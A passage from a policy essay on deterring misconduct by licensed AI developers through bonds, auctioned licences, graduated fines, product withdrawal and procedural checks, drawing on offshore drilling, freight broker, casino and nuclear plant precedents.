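An open market may have more firms, each with its own bond, but the bonds still cost customers less in total than restricted entry does unless there are more than five and a half times as many firms. Society saves less than customers do, because most of the $222 million is a transfer from customers to the holder or the government, while money tied up in a bond could have been used productively.

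A new firm's existing value is a poor substitute for a bond. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, analysed a similar problem with employees whom an employer cannot watch all the time. An employer can pay little at first and more later, so that a worker gradually builds up deferred pay that would be lost on dismissal. But this deters shirking only once the deferred pay reaches the gain from shirking divided by the chance of getting caught. An up-front bond of that size deters it from the first day. An employer who cannot ask for a bond has to pay the same sum on top of the market wage, much as customers pay a scarcity rent when the government does not require a bond.

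A regulator could require a bond only for the part of the deterrent that a firm's own value does not supply. If *B* is the bond, the firm is deterred when *qB + dqV ≥ g*, so the smallest sufficient bond is

*B = g/q − dV*

In the example, a firm with $1 billion of its own value at stake would post $1.1 billion, and one with $2.22 billion would post nothing.

American offshore drilling rules use a similar idea. Companies must eventually plug their wells and remove their platforms. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026) describes a 2024 rule that requires companies to provide extra security, such as a bond, unless they have an investment-grade credit rating or oil and gas reserves worth at least three times the clean-up cost. A credit rating works here because it measures a company's ability to pay its debts.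 An AI regulator would need to know how much a developer would lose by losing its licence, which is harder to measure.

### Why an auctioned licence still deters

A firm that pays $2.22 billion for a licence has as much to lose as one that got it free. The same is true of someone who buys a taxi medallion. The firm cannot recover the price however it behaves, but its future income of $222 million a year depends on keeping the licence. In Becker and Stigler's scheme, a government can similarly charge officials an entrance fee to recover their extra pay without weakening their reason to stay honest.

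This works only if the firm pays at the start. If the government instead charged $222 million every year, the fee would take the whole rent, and a firm that lost its licence would lose nothing.

A large up-front payment encourages borrowing, which weakens the penalty. If the buyer borrows $2 billion against the licence and has no other assets, revocation costs its owners only about $222 million, and the lenders bear the rest. The threat of revocation then deters misconduct that would gain the owners up to $20 million, instead of up to $200 million.

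The owners may even prefer to gamble if the licence loses value. Suppose the loss leaves the firm worth $1.8 billion, while it still owes $2 billion. A reckless project has a 20 per cent chance of raising the firm's value to $3 billion and otherwise cuts it to $1 billion. The project lowers the firm's value by $400 million on average, but the owners would have nothing without it, and if it succeeds they keep $1 billion after repaying the debt.

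Debt can also obstruct revocation. In the 1990s the United States auctioned mobile licences to small businesses on credit. One of them, NextWave, went bankrupt, and in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission could not cancel its licences merely because the company had stopped paying for them. A government can demand cash or limit how much bidders borrow, but either rule favours companies that are already rich.

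### What a bond costs

The 2 per cent carrying cost is an assumption, and real costs vary a lot. When the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management proposed relaxing the offshore rule in March 2026, it estimated that the change would cut the required security by about $6.2 billion and save companies about $484 million a year, or nearly 8 per cent of that security. At that rate a $2 billion bond would cost $156 million a year, much closer to the $222 million rent. At about 11 per cent, the bond would cost as much as the rent.

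The offshore figure is probably too high for a bond that a firm forfeits only for misconduct. More than 30 offshore companies have gone bankrupt since 2009, so anyone who guarantees their clean-up costs will charge for the risk of having to pay.

Bonds for American freight brokers, who match cargo with trucking companies, seem much cheaper. The federal truck-safety agency (FMCSA) estimated in its 2013 rule, *Amendments to Implement Certain Provisions of the Moving Ahead for Progress*, that a new $75,000 bond requirement would cost about $15.9 million a year. That is about $740 for each of the roughly 21,600 brokers then registered, or about 1 per cent of the bond.

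A regulator can also make the bond smaller by detecting more misconduct. If it doubled the revocation probability to 20 per cent, a $1 billion bond would be enough, and each firm would save $20 million a year at the 2 per cent rate. The extra inspections are worthwhile if they cost less than $20 million a year per firm.

In theory the regulator could instead inspect very rarely and require an enormous bond. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) asked why employers don't do this with their workers. Employers rarely ask for bonds, yet about 7 per cent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983. Dickens and colleagues thought the most likely reasons were legal limits on penalties in contracts and the damage that harsh punishment does to morale. In *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, Shogren, Herriges and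 Govindasamy (1991) expected legal restrictions to limit pollution bonds too, as would firms' lack of cash and the temptation to abuse the arrangement.

That temptation matters when a government holds $2 billion of a company's money. An employer who holds a worker's bond can gain by falsely accusing the worker. Dickens and colleagues point out that giving forfeited bonds to charity would not solve this problem, because the employer could still threaten to make the worker forfeit the bond unless the worker accepted lower pay. An administration in a dispute with an AI developer could make the same kind of threat, so an independent court or tribunal should decide whether the developer forfeits its bond.

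If an insurer posts the bond and cannot recover the loss from the firm, the firm's owners lose little when the regulator takes the bond, and the firm's incentive to comply depends on how closely the insurer monitors it. Trout favours compulsory insurance for AI catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it owns alone, because the developer would in effect be insuring itself. Insurance pays victims, but taking a bond backed by the developer's own money punishes rule-breaking more directly.

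### Firms that cannot afford the bond

Bonds are hardest on firms without much money. A new laboratory that needs $1 billion to train its first model would have to raise $3 billion if the government also required a $2 billion bond. If only a few firms could raise that much, the bond would create a scarcity rent, as high compliance costs can.

When the bond for most freight brokers rose from $10,000 to $75,000 in 2013, many left the register. Overdrive's *35% of brokers have authority revoked in bond increase measure* (2013) reported that, by a brokers' group's count, the number of active brokers fell by 7,561, or 35 per cent, within ten days. But CCJ's *Thousands of brokers lose authority but is it due to bond increase* reported that, according to another trade body, the TIA, many of them had not been doing business for some time. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the departing firms had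 handled only a small share of the country's freight. Competition therefore probably fell much less than the number of brokers did.

The TIA had helped negotiate the increase, which could have protected its members from small rivals. Two truckers' groups also supported it. Truckers had their own reason to do so, because the bond helps pay them when a broker does not.

A more expensive licence also gives firms more reason to operate without one. The Small Business in Transportation Coalition (2020), an advocacy group, claimed that some former brokers had continued to operate illegally by calling themselves "dispatchers".

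Small businesses would have had to provide about $6 billion of the $6.9 billion in new security required by the 2024 rule on offshore leases, according to *US Interior Department announces ‘rollback’ of supplemental financial assurance rule* (Offshore magazine, 2026). The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small firms within the federal government, objected that the rule made them pay for duplicate cover. Former owners of an offshore lease remain liable for clean-up obligations that arose before they sold it, so the 2026 proposal would exempt a company from providing the security if a previous owner had good enough credit. That would protect taxpayers, but it would do little to make the current operator careful, because a previous owner would pay if the operator went bankrupt.

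Matching the bond to the gain from misconduct, rather than to the possible harm, would reduce the burden on small firms. If a laboratory could save $2 million by skipping a safety test, and doing so carried a 10 per cent chance of losing its licence, it would need a bond of only $20 million, even if the harm could run to billions. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the oversight of frontier AI, suggests that rules be proportionate to a developer's capabilities and that small developers be able to share supervisory services. But a small laboratory may gain far more than the cost of the test if skipping it puts the laboratory ahead of its rivals.

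Political pressure can also reduce a bond until it no longer deters anyone. In 2015 Congress's audit agency found that bonds and similar security covered less than 8 per cent of an estimated $38.2 billion in offshore clean-up costs, mainly because officials kept waiving the requirement. Industry groups and several states later sued to block the 2024 rule requiring new security, and by March 2026 the government had not yet demanded it. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior announces eased requirements for public lands oil drilling* that the Interior Department also planned to ease bond requirements for drilling on public land. Bonds do not end lobbying, but firms that lobby for a lower bond for everyone are at least not asking the government to keep rivals out.

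### Penalties a regulator would be willing to use

None of these designs deters misconduct if the regulator never imposes the penalty. Fines are the easiest penalty to impose, as the large ones against Crown and Star showed, and they can rise with the seriousness of the offence. If a firm would forfeit its whole bond for filing a report late, it would have no further reason not to hide a dangerous test result. A regulator might take 1 per cent of the bond for the late report and all of it for hiding the test result. With a graduated scale, however, firms will argue about where each offence belongs.

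Regulators can also use fines to encourage developers to report their own violations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties, or immunity, for developers that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. If a hidden violation has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a $500 million fine, staying silent costs the developer $50 million on average, so it will report the violation if the reduced fine is lower than that. But a reduced fine of $30 million would also make the violation cheaper for a developer that planned to commit it and then confess.

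Suspending one product or plant can cost a company far more than a fine, as it did at Davis-Besse. In the late 1980s the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had to shut because operators were sleeping in the control room. Dickens and colleagues report that its owners faced a $1.35 million fine and a closure of more than 20 months. Replacement power cost about $14 million a month during the closure, or at least $280 million in all, and shareholders bore most of that.

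The US Federal Aviation Administration likewise grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, while Boeing went on selling other aircraft. *Certified Safe* proposes attaching legal conditions to the release of each AI model, which would let a regulator withdraw a model without shutting down its developer. The cost of a withdrawal falls partly on the developer's customers, as the cost of the grounding did on airlines that had to cancel flights.

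If a business has to stay open, the regulator can replace its managers. The owners of Crown and Star kept the profits when this happened, but a regulator can also make the owners give up the business. In 2007 New Jersey refused to renew the licence of the Tropicana casino in Atlantic City and put a retired judge in charge. The former owners lost the casino, but it stayed open until new owners took over in 2010. The sale took more than two years, partly because of the recession. An AI laboratory would be harder to run this way, since few outsiders have the expertise and its best researchers could leave.

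A continuity plan sets out in advance how customers would manage if a licence holder had to stop. Under an AI developer's plan, rivals might take over essential customers, with enough computing power reserved to serve them. If the plan made the regulator willing to revoke a licence in one in five detected cases instead of one in ten, the necessary bond would halve and its annual cost would fall from, say, $80 million to $40 million. The plan would then be worth having if it cost less than $40 million a year.

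Large banks have had to prepare such plans since the 2008 crisis. They help only if a government is willing to follow them. When Credit Suisse failed in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS instead of using the plan they had prepared.

### Making favouritism harder

Published criteria leave officials with fewer favourable decisions to sell. Offshore regulators used to decide whether a company had to post an extra bond by using five criteria, including "business stability" and "reliability", without explaining how much weight each carried. The 2024 rule replaced them with the credit rating and the reserves test, which outsiders can check more easily. But the rule dropped one criterion that covered a company's record of obeying the law, so a company with good credit and a poor record could now avoid the bond. A single threshold is also an obvious target for lobbying. The 2026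 proposal would lower the required credit rating by three grades.

Deadlines make it harder for an official to demand money for a quick decision, but they can force a regulator to decide before it understands the risk. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to block an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. What happens when time runs out matters as much as the length of the deadline, because automatic approval puts the public at risk and automatic refusal lets an official reject an applicant by doing nothing.

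Written reasons let applicants, courts and the public check whether officials treated similar firms alike. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management published its arguments and cost estimates for the offshore proposal and invited comments for two months, so outsiders can question them. Decisions on individual AI models would be harder to publish, because an explanation might reveal how to misuse the model. The regulator could give the full reasons to the developer and an appeal court and publish a shorter version. Writing reasons would still leave its staff less time for inspections.

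An appeal can correct a biased decision, but a guilty firm can also use one to delay its punishment. If a firm forfeits a $2 billion bond only after a three-year appeal, the loss is worth about $1.46 billion when it commits the offence. The 2024 offshore rule discouraged such delays by requiring companies to post an appeal bond for the full disputed amount if they wanted to suspend a demand during an appeal. The 2026 proposal would drop this requirement, which also made it expensive to challenge a mistaken demand.

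Separating responsibilities makes it harder for one official to favour a firm throughout the process. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the United States split offshore leasing and safety enforcement between two bureaus. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that the Interior Department recombined them in July 2026, despite warnings from people who had investigated offshore regulation after the spill. It is too early to know whether safety will suffer.

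The earlier split was incomplete because the leasing bureau both wrote the bond rules and decided which companies had to post bonds. An AI regime could have one body write the safety conditions and another decide whether each developer meets them. The two would have to share or compete for scarce technical staff, and the body writing the conditions might be slower to learn which rules fail in practice.
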